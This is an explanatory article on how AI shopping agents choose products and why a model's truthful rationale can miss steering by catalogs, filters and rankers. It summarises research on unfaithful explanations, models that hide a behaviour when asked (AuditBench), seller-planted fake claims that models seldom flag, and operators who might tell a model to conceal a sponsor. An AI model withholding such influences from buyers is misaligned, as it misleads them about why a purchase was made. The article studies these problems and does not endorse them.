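# When an AI shopping agent's honest reasons miss steering elsewhere in the system

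## How a shopping agent gets from a request to a purchase

A shopping agent is software that finds and chooses a product for a buyer and, if the buyer allows it, pays for it. The buyer types a request, such as "wireless headphones for long flights, under $200". A large language model, a program that reads text and writes text in reply, turns the request into a search, reads the results and picks a product. It usually adds a sentence or two explaining why. But other programs, often controlled by other companies, determine beforehand which products the model can choose from, and a true explanation of the model's choice may leave out their effect on it.

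Such agents have become easy to build. On October 13, 2026, Shopify, whose software runs online stores for independent merchants, opened Shop MCP, which lets any compatible AI assistant search more than a billion products and complete a purchase through a single connection. According to Infobae's *Shopify permite que cualquier asistente de IA compre dentro de su catálogo* (2026), an agent could previously find a product in Shopify's catalog but had to send the buyer to the store's website to pay, and buying inside an assistant required a separate deal, like the one Shopify signed with Meta in September. Shopify had already stopped requiring developers of shopping agents to get its approval in June.

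### The parts of the system and who runs them

In *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, an essay on what it would take to trust AI agents, Alglave (2026) separates running the model from running the system around it. The model produces a plan, a ranking or a choice of tool, and the surrounding system calls the tool, looks things up in memory and manages what the model reads. Her example is her grandmother renewing a passport through an AI interface, where one component proposes the next step while others fetch the rules on photographs, save her place when the doorbell interrupts her, and file the form.

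A shopping agent system is everything between the buyer's request and the purchase: the catalog, filters, ranking, tools, instructions and language model. A stage is a part of the system that takes an input and passes on a result. A stage is upstream if it acts before the model chooses.

Four parties besides the buyer have a hand in it. Sellers list the products. A catalog provider, such as Shopify, gathers the listings and runs the search over them. The operator is the company that builds the agent on top of a model and writes its standing instructions. The model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model. One company may fill several of these roles (a retailer with an assistant in its own store is seller, catalog provider and operator at once), but in the open arrangement that Shop MCP makes possible they are often strangers to one another. A purchase passes through their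 hands roughly in this order:

| Part of the system | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Sets out what the buyer wants | Buyer |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Operator |
| Catalog | Holds listings, prices and ratings | Sellers and catalog provider |
| Filter | Removes products that fail a condition | Catalog provider and operator, partly the buyer |
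| Ranker | Scores the rest and passes on the top few | Catalog provider, sometimes with the operator's settings |
| Tool result | Carries those few to the model | Catalog provider sends it, operator's software hands it over |
| Model step | Picks a product | Model developer, through training; operator, through choice of model and instructions |
| Rationale | Gives the buyer a reason | Same as the model step |
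| Checkout | Places the order | Buyer, directly or through a spending limit |

### From the request to the order

The operator's software combines the buyer's request with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator that the buyer usually does not read. The system prompt may set a tone, forbid certain products or tell the model how to choose. The model's context is all the text it receives before it answers, meaning the instructions, the request and whatever the tools return.

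Instructions can conflict, and the model developer trains the model to handle these conflicts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, contains a "chain of command" for this. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the chain covers instructions from OpenAI, developers (the company's word for operators) and users.

The model has no built-in product catalog, so it needs a tool, which is a function in outside software that the model can ask to run. Shopify's tools use the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, MCP replaces the custom connections that developers used to write for each new data source.

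Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the exchange message by message. The operator's application requests a list of tools from a server, here Shopify's. The list gives each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The model selects a tool, the application sends the call, and the server runs the tool and returns a tool result, which is the output of that one call as text, images or structured fields. The application then passes the result to the model.

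The model never looks at the catalog itself. It reads one result, which the server composes and the operator's application passes along. The Model Context Protocol (2025) makes that application responsible for gathering the context and lets it manage the context as it likes. An operator can therefore shorten a result, reorder it or remove fields from it before the model reads it.

An agent can search Shopify's catalog using a text query, filters and facts about the buyer, such as country, postal code, language and intent, according to Shopify's *Global Catalog MCP*. ChatGPT users can find Shopify merchants' products through this catalog by default, and The Paypers' *Shopify launches agentic storefronts for AI channels* reports that brands on other platforms can join through a separate plan.

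However, Shopify generates or enriches some of the text the model reads about sellers' goods: the product description, the list of top features and the selling points. Shopify's *Global Catalog extension* cautions developers that these fields vary in accuracy and should not be treated as the merchant's own text.

The filter drops every product that fails a condition. "Under $200" becomes a price ceiling, and Shopify leaves out products that aren't ready for sale unless the caller asks for them. Operators can also save their own filters in advance, and according to Shopify's *About Catalogs*, these always take precedence.

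The ranker scores and sorts the remaining products, then passes on the top of the list. The products that reach the language model are called the shortlist. Some cut of this kind is hard to avoid, because reading takes a lot of computation. *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process in systems that recommend videos or goods, where a fast, simple program narrows an enormous pool to a manageable set and a slower, more accurate one puts that set in order. A shopping agent adds a language model at the end, which is slower still.

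Shopify returns 10 products per request by default and 50 at most, though an agent can ask for more pages, up to 1,000 results. In one of the company's examples, which uses fictional products, a search for trail running shoes has an estimated 142 matches but returns one shoe, because the request asked for one. A model with that result in its context could report that other shoes exist, but not which ones or why this shoe came first.

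An operator that Shopify has admitted to its program can have paid placements blended into the ranked results and earn a commission on the resulting purchases, under the terms in Shopify's *Earn with promoted placements*.

Next, the model reads its context and picks a product. Search Engine Journal isolated this model step in October 2026. Its reporter searched Shopify's catalog through Shop MCP, saved the top 20 results for each search, and gave the same lists to three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). The models saw each product's title, store, price, star rating, review count, summary and first three features. The reporter instructed them briefly to choose the one product they would buy and give a one-sentence reason. The shopper's request was only search words such as "coffee beans".

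In six searches, with 50 picks per model per search, the three models never all had the same favorite. Each model was fairly consistent, though. On average, Sonnet picked its favorite 94% of the time, Opus 89% and Haiku 67%. For coffee, Haiku and Sonnet leaned toward the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus chose a medium roast 48 times out of 50 and called it "the safest crowd-pleaser". The choice of model therefore affects what gets bought, and the buyer rarely makes that choice. The test covers only one family of models and a deliberately bare request. A real agent would add a system prompt and perhaps a shopping history, which could easily outweigh differences of this size.

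In the same test, Shopify's catalog listed one steel water bottle with 447,221 reviews, while the seller's own page showed 6,537. Haiku picked the bottle 45 times out of 50 and cited the larger figure every time. It had no tools or web access, so it had to take the catalog's figure on trust. The reason it gave accurately reported what was in its context.

The rationale is the reason the model states for its choice. The buyer reads it in the operator's application, perhaps next to a picture and a price, then approves or declines the purchase. By default, Shopify requires the buyer to confirm before any money moves, Infobae reports, but a buyer can also set a weekly, monthly or total budget within which the agent pays on its own. Agents that work inside the buyer's browser have to show the current order and its total and get permission to place it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Shopify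 Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*. Confirmation guards against an agent that buys the wrong thing or spends too much. It does less about steering, because the buyer sees one product and its price, but not the products that the filter and the ranker dropped.

### Six headphones, two runs

A small invented example makes the effect of one upstream stage easy to trace. Six pairs of headphones, A to F, pass the filter for the request above. Each has a fit, a number from 0 to 100 for how well it suits this buyer, and a commission, the percentage of the price that the seller pays out on a sale. The ranker computes

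score = fit + *w* × commission

and passes the three highest scores to the model. The weight *w* is a setting of the ranker, and the company that runs the ranker controls it.

To give the model step every advantage, the example assumes that the model judges fit without error and always picks the best fit on its shortlist. In reality, no catalog contains a true fit score for a buyer, and models misjudge things. The model in the example sees features and prices but not the commissions, the scores or *w*. The example also leaves out payment labels, which show that someone pays for a product's placement or sale, although Shopify does label promoted products.

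| Headphones | Fit | Commission (%) | Score at *w* = 0 | Score at *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 86 | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| C | 83 | 2 | 83 | 89 |
| D | 80 | 6 | 80 | 98 |
| E | 76 | 8 | 76 | 100 |
| F | 69 | 10 | 69 | 99 |

With *w* = 0, the score equals the fit. The shortlist is A, B, and C, and the model picks A. Its rationale, "Of the options I compared, this pair fits your request best," is true.

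With *w* = 3, the shortlist ranks E first, F second and D third. The model picks D and gives the same one-sentence rationale, which is still true because D has a fit of 80, against 76 for E and 69 for F. The buyer gets a pair that scores ten points lower on fit than A, and someone earns 6 percent on the sale. Commercial steering is a change like this one, which serves a seller's or operator's income and which the buyer did not ask for.

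The model corrects some of the steering. The ranker put E first and D last among the three shortlisted products, but the model ignored that order and chose the best of them. It could not choose A, which ranked fourth, eight points short of the shortlist.

Smaller weights show that the purchase changes because A is cut from the shortlist. At *w* = 2, D and E both score 92 and A is third with 90, so the model still sees A and picks it. At *w* = 2.1, F ties A (69 + 21 = 90). At any larger weight, F pushes A off the shortlist and the model buys D.

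When a buyer asks "why these headphones?" after the second run, the rationale explains only why the model chose D over E and F. It does not explain why the model was choosing among those three when three better-fitting pairs had passed the same filter. The rationale is word for word the same in both runs, so the buyer cannot tell from it which run took place.

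## What a truthful reason from the model can and cannot reveal

The question "why these headphones?" covers both why the model picked this pair over the others on its shortlist (the choice question) and why those pairs were on the shortlist at all (the shortlist question).

A salesperson usually knows roughly what is in the stockroom and which brands pay her a bonus, so if she is honest, she can tell a customer about both. A shopping agent splits up that knowledge. The ranker applies the ranking rules, but the language model that talks to the customer has never read them.

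A rationale is sincere if it conceals nothing relevant that the model saw. It is faithful if it names the factors that drove the model step. Faithfulness is harder to achieve, since a model can miss an influence on its choice without hiding anything. A system explanation explains why the whole agent system, including its upstream stages, selected this product. A sincere and faithful rationale can still leave much of that unexplained.

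Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this point in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*. They argue that explaining one component can show why an agent took a particular action, but not why a long series of steps went wrong. They also argue that current methods lack "system-level provenance", a record of which part of the system decided what. They mostly have in mind systems in which several agents pass work to one another and errors build up over time. In shopping, the same gap in explanation can arise with just one model and one ranker, even when nothing malfunctions.

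### The argument in symbols

Let *U* stand for the upstream rules, meaning whatever the filter, the ranker and the operator's software do to the catalog before the model reads anything. *X* is the context, *Y* the product the model chooses and *R* its rationale. The rules shape the context, and the context shapes the choice and the rationale:

*U* → *X* → (*Y*, *R*)

No arrow runs straight from *U* to the model's output, because the model works from *X* alone. In symbols,

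P(*Y*, *R* | *X*, *U*) = P(*Y*, *R* | *X*)

where the vertical bar means "given". Someone who knows the context and wants to predict what the model will pick and say gains nothing from learning the upstream rules as well. The statement concerns probabilities because a model's output can vary between runs on the same text.

Now take two different sets of rules, *u*₁ and *u*₂, that happen to produce the same context *x*. Then

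P(*Y*, *R* | *x*, *u*₁) = P(*Y*, *R* | *x*) = P(*Y*, *R* | *x*, *u*₂)

The model chooses and explains in the same way under *u*₁ and *u*₂. Any check that uses only *X*, *Y* and *R*, whether done by a fact-checker, a second model acting as judge or a person reading the transcript, will therefore produce the same pattern of results under both. Even a more accurate check of this kind could not distinguish them.

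This could happen in the headphone example if the operator's software always put the shortlist in alphabetical order. A ranker that weights commissions heavily would then produce the same shortlist of D, E and F as a ranker without that weight on a day when A, B and C have sold out. In both cases, the model reads the same text, buys D and gives the same reason. On the sold-out day, the buyer gets the best pair in stock, but with the commission weight, the buyer gives up ten points of fit.

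Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, leads to the same place:

P(*U* | *X*, *Y*, *R*) = P(*U* | *X*) × P(*Y*, *R* | *X*, *U*) / P(*Y*, *R* | *X*) = P(*U* | *X*)

The fraction equals 1 because its top and bottom are the same. So an auditor who has read the whole context learns nothing more about the upstream rules from the model's reason. The buyer, who has not read the context, can learn something from the reason, but only what the context contained. For example, if the model mentions that every result came from one seller, the buyer learns about *X*, and through it a little about *U*.

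### How well the premises hold

The premise that the model works from *X* alone describes the software almost literally. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes a model as stateless, meaning it keeps nothing between calls except what the caller puts back into its prompt. If an agent remembers last month's purchase, that memory is part of the context.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats a decision as a function of the prompt and hidden factors, such as the model's tendencies and random noise. The explanation is a function of the prompt, the decision and separate hidden factors. A shop's ranking rules can affect either one only through the prompt. A model may have learned in training that online catalogs often carry paid placements, and its explanation may mention this. But that general knowledge would be the same whether or not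 anyone had paid for placement in this search.

The weaker premise, that different rules produce the same context, is often false. An unpaid ranking would not have included a payment label on a product, and a list made up entirely of one seller's goods is at least odd. When *X* contains clues like these, the model can report them.

Models seem to make little use of such clues unprompted, at least in the one close test so far. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of seven beauty products, supplements, job postings or rental listings to rank. One listing included a harmless-looking line about an invented substance, such as "Does not contain blizyester", and a simulated web search returned a snippet linking that substance to some harm. When the researchers asked directly whether the substances and snippets were real, most models recognized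 almost all of them as fake. While ranking, however, most models treated the substance as real and almost never flagged manipulation. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, flagged it in at most 10% of the runs that used the search tool. That figure may not apply to a ranker's steering, because the trick in this test came from a seller and a payment label is a much plainer clue than a fake chemical. The test still suggests that a model can have the relevant knowledge and not use it.

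Real agents also take many steps, and the model writes the search queries itself. It might seem that this gives the model a view of what happens upstream. *From Features to Actions* (2026) describes an agent's run as a sequence of internal states, actions and observations. Write *h* for everything the model has read and written up to a given step, *a* for its next action (a query, say) and *o* for the result that comes back. The probability of a whole run is then the product, over all the steps, of

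P(*a* | *h*) × P(*o* | *h*, *a*, *U*)

The upstream rules appear only in the second factor. So when an auditor compares how well two candidate sets of rules account for the run, the terms for the model's queries and reasoning cancel out, and only the search results count as evidence.

Taking many steps helps in one way, because two sets of rules then remain indistinguishable only if they return the same results for every query the agent wrote. An agent that has read about D, E and F and then searches for a rival brand by name may find A. It would then know that the earlier search had left out a better pair, but not whether the cause was a filter, a commission or the length of the results page.

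Checking that each result is accurate doesn't reveal steering either. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests search agents against bad results, points out that sponsored pages may be accurate and still appear prominently because of commercial interests. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), the model sees only each result's title, web address and timestamp, and can then open the page to read its text. The type of source, the page's origin and any label marking it as an attack stay in hidden fields that only the researchers read. A shopping catalog could also keep its commission rates in a field hidden from the model.

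The argument does not cover steering inside the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. If a developer trains a model to prefer one brand, the upstream rules and the context stay the same, but P(*Y*, *R* | *X*) itself changes. The steering then happens within the model step, so a faithful rationale would have to mention it. Researchers can also look for it by studying the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses AuditBench, a benchmark of models with a hidden behavior that they do not disclose when asked and that an investigating agent has to uncover. On two groups of these models, the investigator succeeded 42% to 44% of the time without special help, and 83% to 91% of the time with a tool that pushes the model's internal activity toward honesty. Such a tool would not find a ranker's commission weight, because that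 number is stored on someone else's server.

### Four ways a reason can miss the steering

How much the model's rationale can reveal about commercial steering depends on whether the steering appears in the model's context and, if it does, on what the model does with it.

| Case | What happens | Can the rationale be sincere? | Can it be faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | The steering leaves no trace in the context | Yes | Yes |
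| Reported | The context shows it and the rationale mentions it | Yes | Yes |
| Withheld | The context shows it and the model knowingly leaves it out | No | Not if it affected the choice |
| Unnoticed | The context shows it, it affects the choice and the model does not register it | Yes | No |

A more honest model would report the steering it now withholds, and a model with better insight into itself would report the steering it now fails to notice. Neither improvement would change what the buyer hears in the unseen case, where the steering never reaches the model. One purchase can also mix cases. If a label on headphones E reaches the model but the commission weight that pushed out headphones A does not, the model can report the label, and the buyer may mistake that for full disclosure.

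The order of the list is a likely source of unnoticed steering, since it is in the model's context and a ranker can sell the top places. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured how a product's position on the page affected an agent's purchases. In September 2025, being in the top row had a coefficient of 0.659 in the statistical model of the agent's choices, where a higher number means a stronger effect. The coefficient fell to 0.420 when the agent was instructed to ignore position, so much of the effect remained. An agent influenced this way could easily cite price and ratings as its reasons without concealing anything.

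It is hard to tell from a model's explanation whether the model noticed steering and left it out or never noticed it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) attributes this to the model producing its explanation in a separate computation that runs after the answer. If the explanation omits a known influence on the answer, that later computation may have used the influence without naming it, or may not have used it at all. The transcript looks the same either way, so telling the two apart means examining the computation inside the model.

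Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a partial view. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 models whose weights are public on exam questions with a misleading hint attached, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. He kept the 10,506 cases in which the model gave the answer the hint pointed to, then searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint:

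| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A buyer usually reads only the answer, and so would have seen the hint about a third of the time. Young suspects that the reasoning-only cases, which look like withholding, are a side effect of training rather than deliberate deception. The count is also rough, because the words he used as signs of a hint, such as "source" and "pattern", can appear in thousands of words of reasoning for unrelated reasons, which would inflate the 55.4%. The share ranged from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another, so no single figure describes models in general.

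Other findings from 2025 and 2026 on how well models report their own step are just as uneven. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) used similar hints and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. His own figures for 12 newer and older open models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%, and he notes that three ways of scoring the same cases gave results almost 13 points apart. Larger models seem to do better. When *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to show which edits to a text would change their own answer, each doubling in model size went with a gain of 12 percentage points. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether current tests suit such explanations at all, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations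 on identical input. In the ranking experiment with the invented substance, Davidson and colleagues found that a listing's actual movement disagreed with the model's stated reasoning about 30% of the time. All of these findings concern the reported, withheld and unnoticed cases, and even a model with a perfect score could not report steering it never saw.

### A steered search that passes three faithfulness tests

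Agentic search is the general name for what a shopping agent does when it writes a query, reads the results, thinks and perhaps searches again before answering. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, proposed three definitions of faithfulness for it, one for each point where the agent moves from one kind of text to another:

- **Think-Search:** the query follows from a gap in the agent's knowledge that its preceding thought raised.
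- **Information-Think:** the thought after a search is a valid summary, synthesis or deduction from the results.
- **Think-Answer:** the agent's last thought before answering supports the answer.

On simple factual questions, Search-R1, an openly available search agent, scored 0.935 out of 1 on Think-Search but 0.685 on Information-Think. Its Information-Think score fell to 0.564 on harder questions that require several documents, where another agent, DeSA-7B, scored 0.160. After Zhou and colleagues rewarded faithful reasoning during training, their best version of Search-R1 averaged 0.697 on Information-Think across seven sets of questions, up from 0.608.

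In the steered headphone search, the agent passes every test even though the commission weight determines the purchase. The agent reasons that it needs wireless headphones that suit long flights and cost less than $200, and it searches for exactly that, so Think-Search holds. The search returns D, E and F. The agent notes that D has the longest battery life and the best noise canceling of the three, which matches the results, so Information-Think holds. It concludes that D is the best of the options it compared and recommends D, so Think-Answer holds.

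The three tests use only thoughts, queries, results and answers, all of which belong to *X*, *Y* or *R*. None examines the rules behind the results. Zhou and colleagues had no reason to examine those rules, because they used the same search program and the same copy of Wikipedia throughout, and nobody was paying for a better rank in it. The definitions work for question answering, and a problem arises only if someone takes a high score as evidence that a shopping agent's recommendation is free of steering.

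A method that makes an agent audit itself has the same limit. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a reasoning step as faithful if the evidence accessible to the agent, including documents and tool outputs, supports it well enough. A steered shortlist is a tool output, so "D is the best of these three" passes the audit. The audit could still help the buyer, because overgeneralization is one of the faults it looks for. "D is the best pair under $200" is a claim about the whole catalog based on three products, and an agent that had to correct it would at least tell the buyer how few products it had compared.

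### Asking the assistant for its ranking rules

Shoppers often hear that they should question the assistant itself. City News Service's *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas* recommends asking the assistant to explain its ranking rules, including whether commissions, advertising or stock levels drive its recommendations. The article also suggests rephrasing the request and comparing the answers.

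When a buyer asks about commissions, the model writes its reply from its context. If the context doesn't include the ranker's rules, an honest model can only say that it doesn't know them. The risk is that it gives a fluent answer such as "I rank by relevance, reviews and value for money". This may be a fair account of how the model chose among the products on its shortlist, but the catalog's ranker had already ranked the products, and the buyer will probably think the answer describes both rankings.

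The advice works better when the evidence reached the model. Most of Davidson and colleagues' models identified the invented substance as fake when asked directly, although most had treated it as real while ranking. A direct question about payment labels might likewise reveal a label the model had not mentioned, but it may fail if the operator has told the model to conceal a sponsor. Questions about the context are safer than questions about the rules. A buyer can ask how many products the model saw, whether any had a payment label, whether they came from one seller and whether the search reported more matches than it returned. The model can answer these from what it read, and the answers show the buyer how narrow the comparison was.

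Rephrasing the request is a weak test for steering. A ranker that favors products with higher commissions will usually do so however the buyer words the search, so consistent answers do little to rule it out. Answers can also change without steering, because new wording can bring up different products and models vary in their picks even from an identical list.

City News Service also offers a better test, which is to check whether the results change markedly when the assistant excludes sponsored items. This changes what happens upstream, whereas a question only asks the model about it. Tests that do detect upstream steering work on the same principle. For shoppers, however, the test is limited by the catalog's labels. The search can leave out products marked as sponsored, but a commission weight inside the ordinary ranking is unlabeled and would remain.

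## Filtering and ranking before the model sees the options

A product can miss the shortlist because a filter removed it or because a ranker placed it too low. A ranker scores a product partly on how well it suits the buyer, so a seller with a worse product has to pay enough to make up the difference. A filter removes any product that fails its condition, however well it suits the buyer.

### How products drop out before any ranking

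Some products never enter the catalog. By default, a search of Shopify's global catalog covers any merchant that Shopify counts as eligible, and a brand that sells through other software has to join through the separate plan. An operator can also build its agent on a catalog limited to partners that have signed a deal. If the maker of headphones A sells only from its own website, A is missing from both catalogs, and changing the commission weight would not bring it back.

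Other products are in the catalog but get filtered out because their listings lack data. Suppose the buyer asks for at least 30 hours of battery life, and the filter compares that number with a field in each listing. If the seller of product A left the field blank, A fails, even if its battery lasts 40 hours. Shopify's AI sometimes infers missing fields, but a wrong value can also remove a product. This can happen without anyone paying for it, though large sellers with staff to maintain their listings probably lose fewer products this way.

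Operators can also remove products through a saved catalog, Shopify's term for stored filters that take precedence over a query. In Shopify's developer dashboard, an operator sets the catalog to cover all of Shopify or a specific store, then adds filters, such as a list of permitted product categories. These settings apply to every search that includes the saved catalog's identifier. Shopify presents this as a convenience for agents that would otherwise repeat the same parameters on every request, which is a fair description for an app that sells only running gear.

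The same feature could also steer a buyer. Shopify lets agents filter by shop, and an operator can save the filters it uses regularly. Suppose an operator earns commissions only from the shops that sell headphones D, E and F, and saves a filter for those shops. The buyer asks for the best pair from any store, and the model passes that request on, but the saved filter overrides it. The model receives only D, E and F and picks D. This is the same result as in the run with a commission weight of 3, although this time the ranker gave commissions no weight.

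The model would have trouble noticing that its search was limited to one shop. Shopify's global catalog and its single-store catalogs share three tool names, so the model cannot tell from a name like "search_catalog" whether it is searching a billion products or one shop. Results that all come from one shop are only weak evidence of a limited search, because the full catalog can return them too. When Search Engine Journal searched the full catalog without a shop filter, a single store filled all 20 places for "scented candle", and three stores filled the list for "dog food".

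A buyer who already knows about A may be able to get around the filter, though that buyer has done much of the work the agent was supposed to do. Shopify states the precedence rule for search operations, while a separate tool looks up products by identifier, which an agent can take from a link the buyer shares.

The agent's choice of service can exclude far more products than any one filter. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, give the example of an AI travel agent that can call either Expedia or Booking.com. They call the result "total foreclosure", because the agent never considers the options on the service it did not call. When a search engine favors its own products, competitors may rank lower but can still appear. "Total foreclosure" is slightly too strong for hotels listed on both services, since the agent can still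 consider them, perhaps at a different price. It fits offers that exist on only one service.

Who chose Expedia over Booking.com affects what the model can explain. If the operator connected only Expedia, the operator made that choice before the model ran. If the operator connected both, the model chose between them after reading their names and descriptions, and a faithful rationale would include that choice. In either case, the model can report that it searched only Expedia, but not what Booking.com would have offered.

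### How many brands a search can reach

Catalogs do not usually publish what they leave out, so it is hard to count the products that disappear this way. The nearest large count comes from web search. In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) put 215 buying questions from 19 sectors to two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at low and high reasoning effort. They sorted 533 brands into five tiers by prominence, mostly using outside lists such as Gartner's rankings of software companies, then checked which brands appeared anywhere in the model's queries, the search results or the answer over about 37,000 runs.

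| Tier | Example | Brands that surfaced in at least one run | Chance of surfacing in a relevant query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | Salesforce | 100% | 77% |
| Established challengers | Pipedrive | 100% | 60% |
| Mid-market | Copper | 88% | 23% |
| Specialists | Logz.io | 52% | 8% |
| Regional players | Pennylane | 48% | 3% |

The last column is for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort with Anthropic's own search tool. About half of the specialist and regional brands did not appear in any run.

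The specialists' main obstacle was getting found by the search. Once they surfaced, the models recommended them in 25% to 36% of cases, depending on the model and its effort setting, compared with 25% to 41% for category leaders. Regional brands did worse at both stages, and the models recommended them in 13% to 26% of the cases where they surfaced.

The researchers also ran searches through two outside services, Exa and Brave, in place of the tools that OpenAI and Anthropic provide. Of the specialist brands that surfaced, 60% did so only through Exa or Brave. An operator that picks a search tool for its price or speed therefore also determines, probably without meaning to, which small brands its users can hear about.

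In 750 simulated conversations of four turns each, asking more questions barely changed the rate at which brands appeared, because the simulated buyer mostly asked about brands from the first answer.

There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. The authors work at a company called Unusual, and the paper gives brands advice on marketing to AI, so they have an interest in finding that brands are hard to see. The audit counted a query as relevant if it matched the brand's sector, so a British payroll firm could count as missing from a question that had nothing to do with Britain. Regional brands appeared much more often when the question named their home region. The model also wrote the search queries, and it may have ruled out some brands before it searched. The audit covers only web search, and results could be better or worse with a product catalog that has structured listings.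 Still, the audit shows that a large gap in reach can arise without any sign that someone paid for it.

### How much payment it takes to push out the best product

Products that pass the filters go to the ranker. A ranker that takes payment into account can use a score of this general form:

score = relevance + *w* × payment

Relevance is the ranker's estimate of how well a product matches the request. Payment is what the seller offers, such as a commission or a bid. The weight *w* sets how many points of relevance one unit of payment counts for. In the headphone example, fit is the relevance and commission is the payment.

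Even at *w* = 0, relevance may favor some sellers. According to Search Engine Journal, Shopify's catalog ranks products with more reviews higher, so a good new product starts out ranked lower.

Take a product with relevance *r* and payment *p*, and a less relevant rival with relevance *r′* and a higher payment *p′*. The rival overtakes it once

*w* > (*r* − *r′*) / (*p′* − *p*)

The numerator is how much less relevant the rival is, and the denominator is how much more commission it pays. Headphones A are the most relevant and pay no commission. D overtakes them at 10/6, or about 1.67, E at 14/8 = 1.75, F at 21/10 = 2.1 and C at 7/2 = 3.5. B also pays no commission, so it never overtakes A.

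A shortlist with three places can absorb two of these rivals. The third to pass A is F, which is why A dropped out at 2.1 in the original example. A different number of places gives a different threshold:

| Places on the shortlist | Weight above which A drops out | Purchase at a very high weight | Fit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | F | 21 |
| 2 | 1.75 | E | 14 |
| 3 | 2.1 | D | 10 |
| 4 | 3.5 | C | 7 |
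| 5 | never | A | 0 |

A longer shortlist helps the buyer because A stays on it under a heavier weight, and when A does drop out, the model has a better replacement to choose. With five places, A is always on the shortlist, because only four rivals pay anything. These benefits depend on the model reading the whole list as carefully as the example assumes.

A careful model also changes which weights are profitable. Suppose the ranker's owner earns the commission on whatever the buyer purchases. If the model simply bought the first product on the list, the owner would earn D's 6% once the weight passed 1.67, E's 8% above 2 and F's 10% above 3.5. If the model instead carefully picked the best fit from three, the owner would earn nothing until the weight passed 2.1, and 6% from then on. An owner that looked only at commission income would therefore have no reason to keep the weight just below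 2.1.

Real catalogs serve many buyers, each with a different threshold, so income would rise gradually rather than in one jump. The example also ignores the returns and lost customers that bad purchases cause. Even so, a careful model protects the buyer only as long as the best product still reaches it.

### Qiu and Mei's equation for biased retrieval

The headphone ranker gives the same list every time. Qiu and Mei write the general case in probabilities, for systems that use retrieval-augmented generation. In such a system, a search program fetches documents related to a query and adds them to the model's context, and the model writes its answer from them. For a shopping agent, the documents can be product listings. Their symbol for the fetched set is *D*, replaced here with *L* (for "list") because D is already a pair of headphones:

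P(*x* | *u*, *q*, *s*) = Σ P(*x* | *u*, *L*, *q*) × P(*L* | *q*, *s*)

The sum Σ runs over every list *L* that the search program could return. The symbols stand for the following:

- *x* is the promoted product, and the left side is the probability that the system recommends or selects it.
- *u* is the user's preferences.
- *q* is the query.
- *s* is the scoring function, which depends on what advertisers bid.
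- P(*L* | *q*, *s*) is the probability that the search program returns the list *L*.
- P(*x* | *u*, *L*, *q*) is the probability that the model chooses *x* after reading that list.

Suppose the company that runs the headphone ranker applies a commission weight of 3 to one search in four and a weight of 0 to the rest. The list D, E, F then comes up with probability 0.25, and the model picks D from it every time. The list A, B, C comes up with probability 0.75, and the model never picks D from that one. The probability that the buyer ends up with D is therefore

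0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.25

Without the commission weight, it would be 0. The whole increase comes from the list, because the model treats each list as it would have if nobody had paid.

The equation also shows why such an answer reads as unpaid. The bids appear only in the scoring function *s*, which affects only which list comes back. A search page can print "sponsored" beside a paid link because the advertiser bought that spot on the page. Here the advertiser bought a place among the documents, and no sentence in the answer contains the advertisement. Qiu and Mei conclude that detecting the paid influence would require auditing the search index or the ranking scores, which outsiders usually cannot get.

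All this assumes that the documents contain no sign of payment. A catalog can include one, as Shopify does with its commission field, and the model could then report it.

Qiu and Mei propose a framework but do not measure how common hidden payment is. As of May 2026, the deployments they reviewed were more cautious than the equation allows. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot put labeled ads below the answer, and Perplexity said advertisers could not pay to appear among its related products. Qiu and Mei knew of no production system that openly auctioned places inside the generated text. But researchers have proposed such auctions, including one that retrieves ads for separate passages of an answer according to bid and relevance.

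### What position, tags and badges do to the choice

The order of the shortlist doesn't affect the choice in the headphone model, but it does affect the choices of real models. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* measured this with ACES, a simulator that pairs an AI agent with a mock shopping site. The researchers shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and attached tags at random. Because the tags were random, any difference in how often the agent chose a tagged product came from the tag, not the product's quality.

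They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product a score built from its position, tags, price, rating and reviews, and a product's chance of selection rises with its score relative to the others. The table shows the effect of two tags on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

| Model | With a "sponsored" tag | With an "Overall Pick" badge |
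|---|---|---|
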